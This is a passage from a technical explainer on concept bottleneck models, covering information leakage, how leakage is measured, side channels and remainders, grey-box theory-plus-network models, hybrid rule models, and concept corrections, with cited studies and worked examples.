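In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage of this kind on the knee x-rays. They trained models with one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value. The predictor's typical error in the knee grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained one-concept models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, and the joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42. A single value labelled as one concept therefore predicted the grade nearly as well as all ten concepts, which is hard to explain unless that value carried much more information than the concept it was named after. Independently trained models did about as well as the true concept, with errors from 0.58 to 0.79.

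Training the detector without reference to the final task isn't enough to fix this, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concept values were now "no" for every image, so a predictor using them could only guess and be right half the time. But with sequential training, a label predictor that used the detector's probabilities was right 69 percent of the time.

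The detector's probabilities varied from digit to digit even though the correct answer was always "no". Each probability depends on how far the image lies from the detector's dividing line between "yes" and "no", so it also reflects the image's general shape. The values for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images differ, and position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even 86 percent of the time. The label predictor used this information, although nobody had trained the detector to provide it.

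Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. They generated data from three independent quantities, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive, but gave the model concepts for only two of them. When those two disagree, the answer depends on the third. A predictor using the true values of the two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case. The jointly trained model with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its concept values also predicted the missing quantity, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't help, because the unit didn't consistently match that concept across training runs.

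The digit task is artificial, and real concept lists are rarely so irrelevant. But it shows why a model's tremor value predicting Parkinson's disease well doesn't establish that tremors themselves do.

Weaker evidence comes from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a value. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for a bird's wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the maps for leg color missed the legs. They suspect, however, that saliency methods may be a poor way to test this. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often share nearly the same map, so a map that looks right for one concept may be a coincidence. The bird labels may partly explain these results. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024)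 notes that every photo of a species has the same labels, whether or not the feature is visible. When a bird's legs are hidden, the model has to predict their color from other parts of the image.

### High accuracy with meaningless names

Leakage can go so far that the names don't matter at all. Suppose a trained network's layer holds $a_1$ and $a_2$, and someone defines two "concepts" by picking weights at random:

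$$\text{stripes} = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad \text{long beak} = 3a_1 - a_2$$

Neither "stripes" nor "long beak" has anything to do with its name. But a label predictor can recover the original numbers from them, since $a_1 = (\text{stripes} + 2 \times \text{long beak})/7$ and $a_2 = (3 \times \text{stripes} - \text{long beak})/7$, and then compute whatever the network would have computed.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for models that add a concept layer to an already trained network. If the layer's numbers vary in only $m$ directions, $m$ random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly, even if the layer has many more units. In experiments, random concepts reached competitive accuracy, so a concept model's accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts mean what their names say.

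Schmalwasser and colleagues also describe two ways a concept's name can be wrong without any leakage. First, designers often train the detector on a separate, well-labeled image collection. If "striped" mostly describes fabric there, the detector may respond to something else on birds. The researchers estimate this risk by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily it does so, the larger the possible error. Second, an image-text model may label the images with consistent mistakes, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together. These mistakes teach the detector the wrong concept, whereas random ones can cancel out over many images. The canceling has limits in practice, since Park and colleagues badly damaged bird models by flipping labels at random.

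### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, as the knees at 0.62 and 0.68 show, so researchers have turned to information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty, or entropy $H$, of one bit. The mutual information $I$ between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as what the estimated concepts $\hat{c}$ reveal about the answer $y$ once the true concepts $c$ are known:

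$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

For the 100 knees, knowing the true value leaves one bit of uncertainty about severity. The estimated value removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use two scores. Concepts-task leakage compares how much the estimated and the true value of each concept reveal about the answer:

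$$\text{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_j; y) - I(c_j; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Interconcept leakage makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts. It rises if, for example, the spur value also contains information about how narrow the joint space is. When the joint space is also on the concept list, this mixing can raise both scores while $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$ stays at zero, because the true concepts already contain that information. The scores by Parisini and colleagues are therefore better for identifying which concept is contaminated, while $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$ isolates information from outside the list.

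To test their leakage scores, Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models that were indistinguishable on ordinary metrics. Two models of computer-generated shapes got every concept and every answer right, and differed only in how much weight training gave to matching the concept labels ($\lambda$ was 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other). When the researchers gave both models the true concept values, the first did as well as a predictor trained on true values, while the second fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores of the two models were clearly different.

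Over eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Calculating that score involves training a small extra network for every pair of concepts, to see how well one concept's value predicts the other's label. Parisini and colleagues found that the score varies a lot from run to run, and that it is clearly positive for models with hard values and independent training, which should have no leakage. Their own scores were close to zero for those models.

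If a model's accuracy drops when it receives the correct concept values, its own values contained something other than the concepts. This test can't rule out leakage, because accuracy may hold up even when leakage is present.

A stronger concept loss reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage scores leveled off above zero as the concept loss weight $\lambda$ grew, and that beyond a value of about 10 the models began to learn the task badly or leak more. They also attribute leakage to an incomplete concept list, concept values that can hold too much information, and a label predictor of the wrong form. For example, if the predictor is linear but the true rule depends on an interaction between concepts, the detector can lower the loss by encoding that interaction in the concept values.

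### The objection that there is no bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that these problems come from the basic design. In their view, a value should be sufficient, meaning it contains all the information about its concept, and minimal, meaning it contains nothing else. The usual concept loss rewards only sufficiency. In the worst case, a value could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

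Their remedy adds a penalty on $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information the value $z_j$ contains about the input beyond the concept itself. In practice, the program sets one target for each state of a concept, +3 for present and −3 for absent, and penalizes the squared distance between the detector's output and the target. It also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the output. Every knee with spurs should then land near +3. A small systematic gap between the outputs for mild and severe knees would raise the penalty, and the noise would mostly hide the gap.

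The fixed targets also make the meaning of a correction clear. In a standard model that uses raw scores, no finite number corresponds to "certainly present", so researchers substitute a high value from the training data, usually the 95th percentile. This also adds any other information that high values encode. With the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues insert +3 instead.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) applies a broader penalty to all the information the concept values contain about the input, while rewarding what they reveal about the answer. On the bird photos, a jointly trained model with soft values improved its Oracle Impurity Score from 4.69 to 2.00 and its accuracy from 70.8 to 72.6 percent. On a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 79.7 to 86.0 percent, close to the opaque model's 86.6 percent.

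The penalty reduced leakage by a much smaller proportion when concepts were missing. After the researchers removed the half of the bird concepts that best predicted the species, the penalty lowered the impurity score from 16.29 to 13.23, a drop of 19 percent, compared with 57 percent for the full list. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so the 19 percent figure may be more realistic.

There are other reasons for caution. Impurity is the measure that Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. The bird models also start from a low accuracy compared with the joint model that Koh and colleagues trained on the same photos, which was right about 80 percent of the time. And when Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information directly, their standard bottleneck models contained *less* information about the input than the penalized versions. They say this is because the standard models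 discard useful information along with the rest. That may be right, but then the penalty doesn't always do what its formula suggests, and some of the gain could come from better training in general.

### What each remedy costs

Galliamov and colleagues trained the main alternatives side by side. Accuracy is in percent, and a lower impurity score is better.

| Model | Bird accuracy | Animal accuracy | Bird impurity |
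|---|---|---|---|
| Soft values, joint training | 70.8 | 87.6 | 4.69 |
| Hard values, joint training | 65.0 | 85.3 | 4.31 |
| Soft values, independent training | 63.9 | 85.2 | not given |
| Hard values, independent training | 64.4 | 83.6 | 3.77 |
| Soft values, joint training, penalty | 72.6 | 87.4 | 2.00 |

Hard values remove the difference between 0.62 and 0.68 by rounding both to 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. A model with soft values was still highly accurate, but with hard values accuracy fell to about 50 percent, as it should. However, rounding also makes a doubtful "present" count as much as a certain one. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by almost six points under joint training.

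Rounding concept values to yes or no can still let extra information through. One yes-or-no value holds at most one bit, but twenty of them can distinguish about a million cases. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than expected. A label predictor trained on rounded values can learn which combinations of mistakes go with which answer.

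Independent training prevents that, because the label predictor learns from the true concept values and not from the detector's output. For the same reason, it can't learn to compensate for the detector's weaknesses, and it does poorly when the concept list is incomplete. The penalized model had the best figures on birds, and on animals it did about as well as the same model without the penalty. However, the strength of a penalty has to be chosen, and Galliamov and colleagues got inconclusive results when they tried six strengths. A more complete concept list would reduce the incentive to leak but require more labeling.

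### The case for tolerating leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are almost never complete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. It proposes allowing "benign leakage", where the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out and can be separated from the part of the value that a person changes when correcting a concept.

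To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss during training. The program sets all named concepts to their true values, leaves the model's other internal numbers alone, and penalizes wrong answers. The label predictor then gets the named information from the concept values, and the other numbers need to supply only what is missing. He suspects that networks settle on this division because it is the simplest solution. In one test, he applied the loss to an otherwise opaque network, with an arbitrary unit assigned to each concept and no concept loss. The units still matched their concepts fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81.

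His main comparison uses only 22 of the bird concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed units and the new loss identified 73.3 percent, with about equally accurate concept values. It was also more accurate on average as both models received more true concept values. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.0, so leakage isn't harmless by default.

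Guide Labs accepts part of this argument. Suppose a concept is leaky, so that a variable named "sports" also encodes gender. Its stated contribution can still predict exactly how the output will change when someone turns it down, so the model meets the first three conditions. It fails the fourth because "sports" describes only part of what the variable encodes.

This defense doesn't cover the knees at 0.62 and 0.68. Within that narrow range, the weight of 100 predicts every change correctly. But a doctor who confirms the spurs will enter 1, a value that never occurred in training, and so overwrite the hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga's 500 units avoid this because they are a side channel, a path to the output that bypasses the named concepts, so corrections to those concepts don't change them.

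At least a quarter of the test birds were identified by the leaky model but not by the independent model, and the 22 concept names probably explain little about those successes. Similar weights on the named concepts don't show how much of a prediction the unnamed units account for. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage explains no more of the task and is much less accurate.

That seems right for a doctor who wants good predictions and a way to correct them, but less convincing for a hospital that wants to be sure its model ignores the scanner tag. If the hospital deleted the tag from the concept list, the unnamed units could pick it up again while every correction to the spurs still worked as expected. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate worry but a general problem of neural networks. But named concepts are supposed to help people find such problems, and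 they can't if the tag's influence runs through unnamed units.

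## Joining a transparent part to an opaque part

A list of named concepts rarely contains everything that determines the answer. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, sort small photos of clothing into ten classes using eight concepts. One concept, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a model that gets every concept right still cannot distinguish the three. A predictor that receives the true concept values is right 60 percent of the time, while an ordinary network is right 92.7 percent of the time.

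Designers can add more concepts, but many add a side channel instead. In the arthritis example, this could be a small network that looks at the whole x-ray and adds one number, $r$, to the score:

$$z = -2 + 2.5n + 1.5s + 1.2t + r$$

The designer hopes that $r$ will capture signs missing from the list, such as cysts in the bone. But the network receives the whole image, so it also responds to the scanner tag. For the same patient as before, the network adds 0.8, which raises the score from 0.3 to 1.1 and the probability from 0.57 to 0.75.

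Leaving out the constant, the named concepts add 2.3 and the side channel adds 0.8, so coverage is 74 percent. A doctor reading the model sees that the tag added 1.2. If the side channel's 0.8 also comes entirely from the tag, the tag's real contribution is 2.0.

### Adding a remainder to the concepts

In 2022, researchers applied this idea to networks that were already trained. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from the vector $e$ that a network computes for an image shortly before its answer. For each concept they take 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of vectors. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, $v_j$, then stands for the concept. The concept value of a new image measures how far its vector extends in that direction:

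$$\hat{c}_j = \frac{e \cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}$$

A linear label predictor $f$, which training pushes to use few concepts, computes an answer from these values. The concept images can come from a different collection, so nobody has to label concepts in the training data. If the resulting model is less accurate than the original network, a second linear function $r$ works on the full vector and adds what is missing:

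$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) + r(e)$$

A person can read the concept values, their weights and the size of the remainder. But the remainder is a weighted sum of unnamed numbers, so nobody can tell what it responds to.

The table shows how the models did with and without the remainder. The first three rows give accuracy and the last two give AUC.

| Task | Concepts | Concepts only | With remainder | Original network |
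|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos, 10 classes | 170 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| Everyday photos, 100 classes | 170 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.701 |
| Bird species | 112 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| Skin lesions | 8 | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 8 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 |

With the remainder added, every model came within about two points of the original network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that eight concepts alone match the original on both skin tasks, but the model using only those concepts fell more than eight points short on the second task.

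A longer concept list can provide some of the same gain in accuracy without a remainder. Replacing the 170 concepts with 527 phrases, which CLIP turned into vectors, raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 52 to 60 percent. Some of that gain may have little to do with the phrases' meaning, as with the random concepts that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested.

The remainder is still common in newer systems. Guide Labs kept one in its language model Steerling-8B, because removing it in a trial lowered the score on a sentence-completion test from about 0.36 to 0.31.

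### Adding a network to a theory

Scientists and engineers often have an equation that explains most of what they measure. Takeishi and Kalousis (2022), in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models*, study models that add a neural network to such an equation:

$$y = f_T(x; \theta_T) + f_D(x; \theta_D) + \text{noise}$$

Here $f_T$ is the theory, with a few unknown constants $\theta_T$, and $f_D$ is a network with many weights $\theta_D$. For a system that changes over time, the same sum can give the rate of change, and a computer solves the equation step by step. A person can read the equation and its constants, and can plot the network's output to see where the theory is inaccurate.

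Takeishi and Kalousis study whether the constants in these models mean anything after training. They don't compare the models' accuracy with that of ordinary networks, but they cite earlier studies in which the combination performed better on new data, including data outside the range used in training. That is plausible, because a good theory still holds where there are no measurements.

An invented example is a spring that pulls back with force $2x + x^2$ when stretched by $x$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The theory is Hooke's law, which gives the force as $\theta x$. With $\theta = 2$, the network can learn the missing $x^2$, and the model fits perfectly. With $\theta = 5$, the network can learn $x^2 - 3x$, and the model fits just as well. Every prediction is still correct, but an engineer who reads off a stiffness of 5 would be badly wrong about the spring.

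Takeishi and Kalousis prove that if the network is flexible enough, then for any choice of the theory's constants, some network weights give almost the same training error. Minimizing the error therefore can't determine the constants, and even absurd ones can fit the data.

The problem is smaller if the network's output goes into the equation. For example, a network could estimate the stiffness from a photo of the spring, and Hooke's law would then give the force. The model has to use the theory, but it can't correct the theory if the $x^2$ term is missing.

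### Turning each concept into a vector

The extra information can also travel inside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models in 2022, in which the label predictor receives a whole vector for each concept in place of a single number. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe how this works. For each concept $j$, the model computes two vectors from the input, $u_j^+$ for "present" and $u_j^-$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept value:

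$$u_j = \hat{c}_j\, u_j^+ + (1 - \hat{c}_j)\, u_j^-$$

Suppose that for one x-ray the two vectors for bone spurs are $(0.9,\, 0.2)$ and $(0.1,\, -0.5)$, and the concept value is 0.4. The label predictor then receives $(0.42,\, -0.22)$. A doctor can read the 0.4 and change it, but can't say what 0.42 and −0.22 stand for. If the doctor sets the value to 1, the predictor receives $(0.9,\, 0.2)$, which the model also computed from this x-ray and which may contain information about much besides spurs.

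In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared these models with ordinary bottlenecks that use hard values. They used the full concept lists first, then cut the bird list from 112 concepts to 22 and the animal list from 85 to 9. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
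|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Predictor with true concept values | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

The vectors made a large difference with short concept lists but little with full ones. On the animals, the embedding model did better than a predictor given the true values of all nine concepts, so it must have used information from outside the list. On the birds, the true values of the 22 concepts are enough to identify 84.9 percent. The hard bottleneck identified only 47.9 percent, so much of its error came from mistakes in detecting the concepts, and the vectors may have helped mainly by making up for those mistakes.

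### How the opaque part takes over

The problem with the spring's stiffness also affects concept models. Suppose the side channel in the arthritis model can measure the joint space as well as the detector can. One version of the model gives the named concept a contribution of $2.5n$, while another gives it only $1.0n$ and moves the other $1.5n$ into $r$. Both make the same predictions, so training that only minimizes error does not favor the readable version.

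Debot and Marra measure how often this matters. They run each model twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average output. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same:

$$\text{SIS} = \frac{\text{inputs with the same answer in both runs}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts determine the answer. The task was to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the identities of those digits. Some of the models had label predictors flexible enough to compute every sum from the concepts alone, but they still relied on the side channel.

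The score is lenient in one respect, because it counts only changes in the final answer. Setting the arthritis model's side channel to 0 lowers the patient's probability from 0.75 to 0.57. The model flags the knee either way, so this patient's prediction counts as independent of the side channel.

### Keeping the opaque part in check

Yuksekgonul and colleagues *fit the readable part first*. They train the concept predictor alone and freeze it before fitting the opaque part, so the concepts explain as much as they can. In the arthritis model, the joint space would keep its full weight of 2.5.

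However, nothing limits the size of a remainder added later. A frozen concept score of 0.3 is of little use if the remainder subtracts 5. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their remainder mostly corrected wrong answers and left confident ones alone, but they concede it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Debot and Marra tested a related method, in which the concept part learns to predict the answer separately from the side channel. On photos of celebrities' faces, the method raised the independence score only slightly.

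*Penalizing the remainder* adds a term to the training loss that grows with the opaque part's influence. For theory-plus-network models, a common penalty is the average size of the network's output. In the spring example, if the stretches are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this penalty selects the stiffness $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\int_0^1 (2x + x^2 - \theta x)^2 \, dx$$

The solution is $\theta = 2.75$, which is much closer than 5 to the true coefficient of 2. It is still too high because a straight line can fit part of the $x^2$. Takeishi and Kalousis discuss another penalty, which discourages correlation between the outputs of the theory and the network. If uncorrelated means that the average product of the outputs is zero, $\theta = 2.75$ meets the condition, but so does $\theta = 0$, where the theory contributes nothing.

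Different penalties can lead to different constants with equally good predictions, so Takeishi and Kalousis suggest choosing the penalty after training. They train the network to work with many values of the constants by drawing them at random from a plausible range and giving them to the network as an extra input. They can then plot any penalty against the constants without retraining. If the plot has no clear minimum for some constant, its estimate deserves little trust. The plots are easy to inspect for one or two constants, but how to handle models with many constants remains an open problem.

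For concept models, Debot and Marra penalize the difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. A designer can adjust the strength of the penalty to choose how much accuracy to give up. In one test, a linear model predicted from a photo whether a celebrity was young. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed units. Adding the penalty shifted the large weights to concepts such as gray hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 percent.

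With the same penalty, models with simple label predictors were accurate on the digit sums only when they relied on the side channel. These predictors can't express rules that depend on combinations of concepts, so the side channel has to supply the combinations as extra inputs, such as "the first concept without the second". A more capable predictor also solves the problem. Debot and Marra gave one model rules from a decision tree and got nearly perfect accuracy and independence from the side channel.

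Kalampalikis and colleagues *randomly switch off the side channel* during training. In each training step, the program removes the entire side channel with a fixed probability, and they recommend 0.8 as a starting point. In those steps, the label predictor has only the concepts to work with, so it learns to use them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the side channel.

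| Task | Without side channel | With side channel | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 57.1 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 71.1 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
| Smiling faces, 7 concepts | 80.7 | 80.9 | 78.5 |

The three concepts added in the second row complete the list and describe the season in which people wear an item. They raised accuracy almost as much as the side channel did in the first row, and everyone can read them.

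Kalampalikis and colleagues also looked at when the side channel was active. Its output varied a lot from image to image for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the eight concepts identify fully. A designer could use such a pattern to decide which concepts to add next.

They measure the balance between the two parts with a score called Concept Channel Importance:

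$$\text{CCI} = \frac{\phi_C}{\phi_C + \phi_S}$$

Here $\phi_C$ is how much the concepts improve the predictions, averaged over adding them to nothing and to the side channel. $\phi_S$ is the corresponding average for the side channel. The researchers recommend keeping the score above 0.5. On birds, when the program switched off the side channel 80 percent of the time, the score stayed above 0.5 with only about a tenth of the concepts left. When the program switched it off 10 percent of the time, the score fell below 0.5 once about 40 percent of the concepts were gone.

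Switching the side channel off in training encourages a model to use its concepts, but doesn't stop it from using the channel for everything else. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that accuracy on incomplete concept lists stayed close to the ordinary network's even when the channel was off in nearly every training step. On the celebrity photos, Debot and Marra found that this method raised independence only up to the point where accuracy would have suffered, and that their penalty raised it further. The comparison gives the penalty an advantage, because the penalty directly targets what their score measures. Still, a designer who wants a firm limit on the opaque part probably needs a penalty.

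None of these methods identifies a feature such as the scanner tag as spurious. But if the tag is on the concept list, a strong penalty should at least move its hidden 0.8 into the named value, so a doctor would see the full 2.0.

A side channel can also make corrections to the concepts ineffective. Marcou and colleagues tested this on the 22-concept bird data. With 500 unnamed units and ordinary training, accuracy hardly changed as they replaced concept values with the true ones. When they added a loss that penalizes wrong answers when the model is given true concept values, similar to Espinosa Zarlenga's, corrections again had a large effect on accuracy. With only 20 unnamed units, corrections affected accuracy even without the extra loss.

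Their model also updates the unnamed units when someone corrects a concept. It treats the raw scores of the concepts and the unnamed units as jointly normally distributed, and learns how they vary together. For one concept score $c$ and one unit $r$, changing $c$ to $c'$ gives a new expected value of $r$:

$$r' = r + \frac{\text{cov}(r, c)}{\text{var}(c)}\,(c' - c)$$

If the arthritis model worked like this and the ratio for the tag were 0.2, a correction that lowered the tag's raw score by 4 would lower $r$ by 0.8 and remove the hidden contribution. Marcou and colleagues warn that the learned covariance for a single image can be small even when the two quantities vary together across images, in which case the correction barely changes the unnamed units.

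### Letting rules decide some of the cases

The two parts don't have to contribute to the same prediction. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, give each case to one or the other. Their model has a set of rules for "yes", $R_+$, a set for "no", $R_-$, and an opaque model $f_b$:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } x \text{ satisfies a rule in } R_+ \\ \text{no} & \text{otherwise, if } x \text{ satisfies a rule in } R_- \\ f_b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

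A person can follow the whole decision when a rule covers the case, but otherwise learns only that no rule applied. In a second version, a linear model decides the cases with clearly high or low scores, and the opaque model decides the rest.

The order of the transparent and opaque parts affects which steps people can follow. Debot and Marra describe the Concept Memory Reasoner, in which an opaque network chooses a rule from a learned list and the model then applies it to the concepts. People can read the rule but can't see why the network chose it.

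Wang and Lin define transparency as the share of cases that the readable part decides. An opaque model scores 0 and a plain rule list scores 1. This number goes directly into training, which minimizes

$$\text{error rate} + \alpha_1 \times \text{number of conditions in the rules} - \alpha_2 \times \text{transparency}$$

Without the last term, the program would use a rule only where it reduced the error, and would leave nearly all other cases to the opaque model. Raising $\alpha_2$ produces a series of models that decide more and more cases by rule. Plotting their accuracy gives a curve from the opaque model to a fully readable one.

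As the rules decided more cases, accuracy changed differently across datasets. On census data, used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, accuracy stayed almost flat until the rules decided about half of the cases. On a survey about young people's exposure to violence, used to predict delinquency, accuracy rose slightly until the rules decided about 80 percent of the cases, then dropped quickly. Accuracy fell steadily on the datasets used to predict whether drivers would accept a coupon and whether New York police would frisk someone they had stopped.

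Wang and Lin also give exact figures for some points on these curves, all in percent:

| Data | Readable part | Decided by readable part | Hybrid accuracy | Opaque model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Two rules | 71.6 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| Census | Linear model | 39.0 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
| Delinquency | Two rules | 80.0 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| Delinquency | Linear model | 85.5 | 90.6 | 90.3 |

Two short rules can therefore replace an ensemble of many trees for most cases with little or no loss of accuracy. But a hybrid isn't always the best choice. On the census data, a single decision tree with fewer than thirty leaves also reached 85.0 percent and decided every case, so the hybrid's main advantage there is its shorter readable part. In a study of heart disease, some hybrids were less accurate than a linear model with only 19 weights.

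The overall share of decisions that are readable also doesn't show who gets them. Both rules for the census data predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the opaque model. One rule covers people who have no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education and no bachelor's degree, and who don't work in technical support. The other covers people aged 41 or under who have no capital gains, work less than 40 hours a week and aren't married to a civilian.

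## Correcting a single prediction

In an intervention, a doctor compares the concept values with the x-ray and replaces any that look wrong. The label predictor then computes the answer again.

In the arthritis example without a side channel, the detector gave $n = 0.2$, $s = 0.4$ and $t = 1$, for a score of 0.3 and a probability of 0.57. Suppose the doctor sees no bone spurs on the x-ray and sets $s$ to 0:

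$$z = -2 + 2.5 \times 0.2 + 1.5 \times 0 + 1.2 \times 1 = -0.3, \qquad p = 0.43$$

The model no longer flags the knee. The doctor could have worked out beforehand that the score would fall by 0.6.

A correct change can still make the answer worse. Suppose the detector missed a narrowed joint space. With the correct values, $n = 1$ and $s = 0$, the score would be 1.7, and the model would rightly flag this knee. A doctor who corrects only the spurs gets a score of −0.3, because the detector's two mistakes had partly canceled each other out.

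The scanner tag's value is correct, since the x-ray does have a tag, but its weight is bad. The doctor can lower the probability to 0.29 by setting $t$ to 0, but would have to enter this false value for every tagged x-ray. A lasting fix requires changing the weight.

A side channel weakens both corrections. In the version where the opaque part adds 0.8, the score starts at 1.1. Setting the spurs to 0 lowers it to 0.5, and the model still flags the knee. Setting the tag to 0 lowers it to −0.1, but the hidden 0.8 remains, even if all of it comes from the tag. Skirzyński and colleagues also describe editing the input. If the doctor paints over the tag, it no longer affects the detector or the side channel, and the score drops to −0.9 if the tag was the source of the whole 0.8. However, the retouched x-ray may look unlike anything in the training data, which could shift other values too.

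### Tests with simulated experts

In 2020, Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by doctors and birdwatchers, using a program that replaced the model's concept values with the labels recorded in the dataset. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colors. This improved the predictions of the independent and sequential models. It also improved those of the joint model that used probabilities, but not those of the more accurate joint model that used raw scores.

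Most later tests use the same method. It takes few resources, is repeatable, and can measure how much accuracy would improve if someone supplied the right values. Skirzyński and colleagues used it on their cartoon robots, where the rule for the right answer is known. The table shows the percentage of robots that a basic concept model classified correctly, compared with 88 percent for an ordinary network.

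| Source of concepts | No correction | Up to one concept corrected | All uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Annotators | 77.6 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| Annotators, with labels from CLIP | 71.9 | 60.8 | 53.6 |
| Language model | 72.7 | 66.6 | 64.1 |

When the model used the concepts in the true rule, correcting one concept per robot was enough to make it more accurate than the ordinary network. The concept that most often needed correcting was whether the robot has knees, which the detector could only guess.

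Accuracy with the annotators' list stayed lower because the list had no concepts for the kinds of foot missing from the training images, and people can only correct concepts that are on the list. Even with every concept corrected, the model was right about only 77 percent of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92 percent of the others.

In the last two rows, replacing the model's values with *correct* ones lowered its accuracy. Rounding the model's own values lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the cause was leakage, which any overwriting destroys.

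A concept embedding model, which passes a vector for each concept, avoided this drop and stayed at about 85 percent on both automated lists. Corrections didn't help it there either, and the researchers found that only about 5 percent of robots had concepts to correct.

### Corrections that contain the answer

Recorded labels can contain information that a person looking at the image wouldn't have. Since all photos of a bird species share the same attribute labels, a complete set of corrections identifies the species. A birdwatcher might see a bird with its legs hidden, or a female whose colors differ from the recorded ones, and would have to enter a different label or leave it blank.

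The knee labels have a milder version of the same flaw, because some of them depend on the grade.

One of the largest tests of 2026 probably has this problem too. The model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* computes values for 4,751 concepts from an image, and for the same concepts from the name of each class. It then picks the class whose values best match the image's, counting only the five concepts that contribute most. To test corrections on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, the researchers raised the value of every concept labeled as present. Each increase was half of what counts as a high value for this model.

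Accuracy rose from 81.74 to 87.06 percent on 50,000 images. The intervention corrected 41 percent of the wrong answers and made 2.7 percent of the right ones wrong, for a net gain of 2,660 correct answers. On birds, accuracy rose from 76.5 to 83.2 percent.

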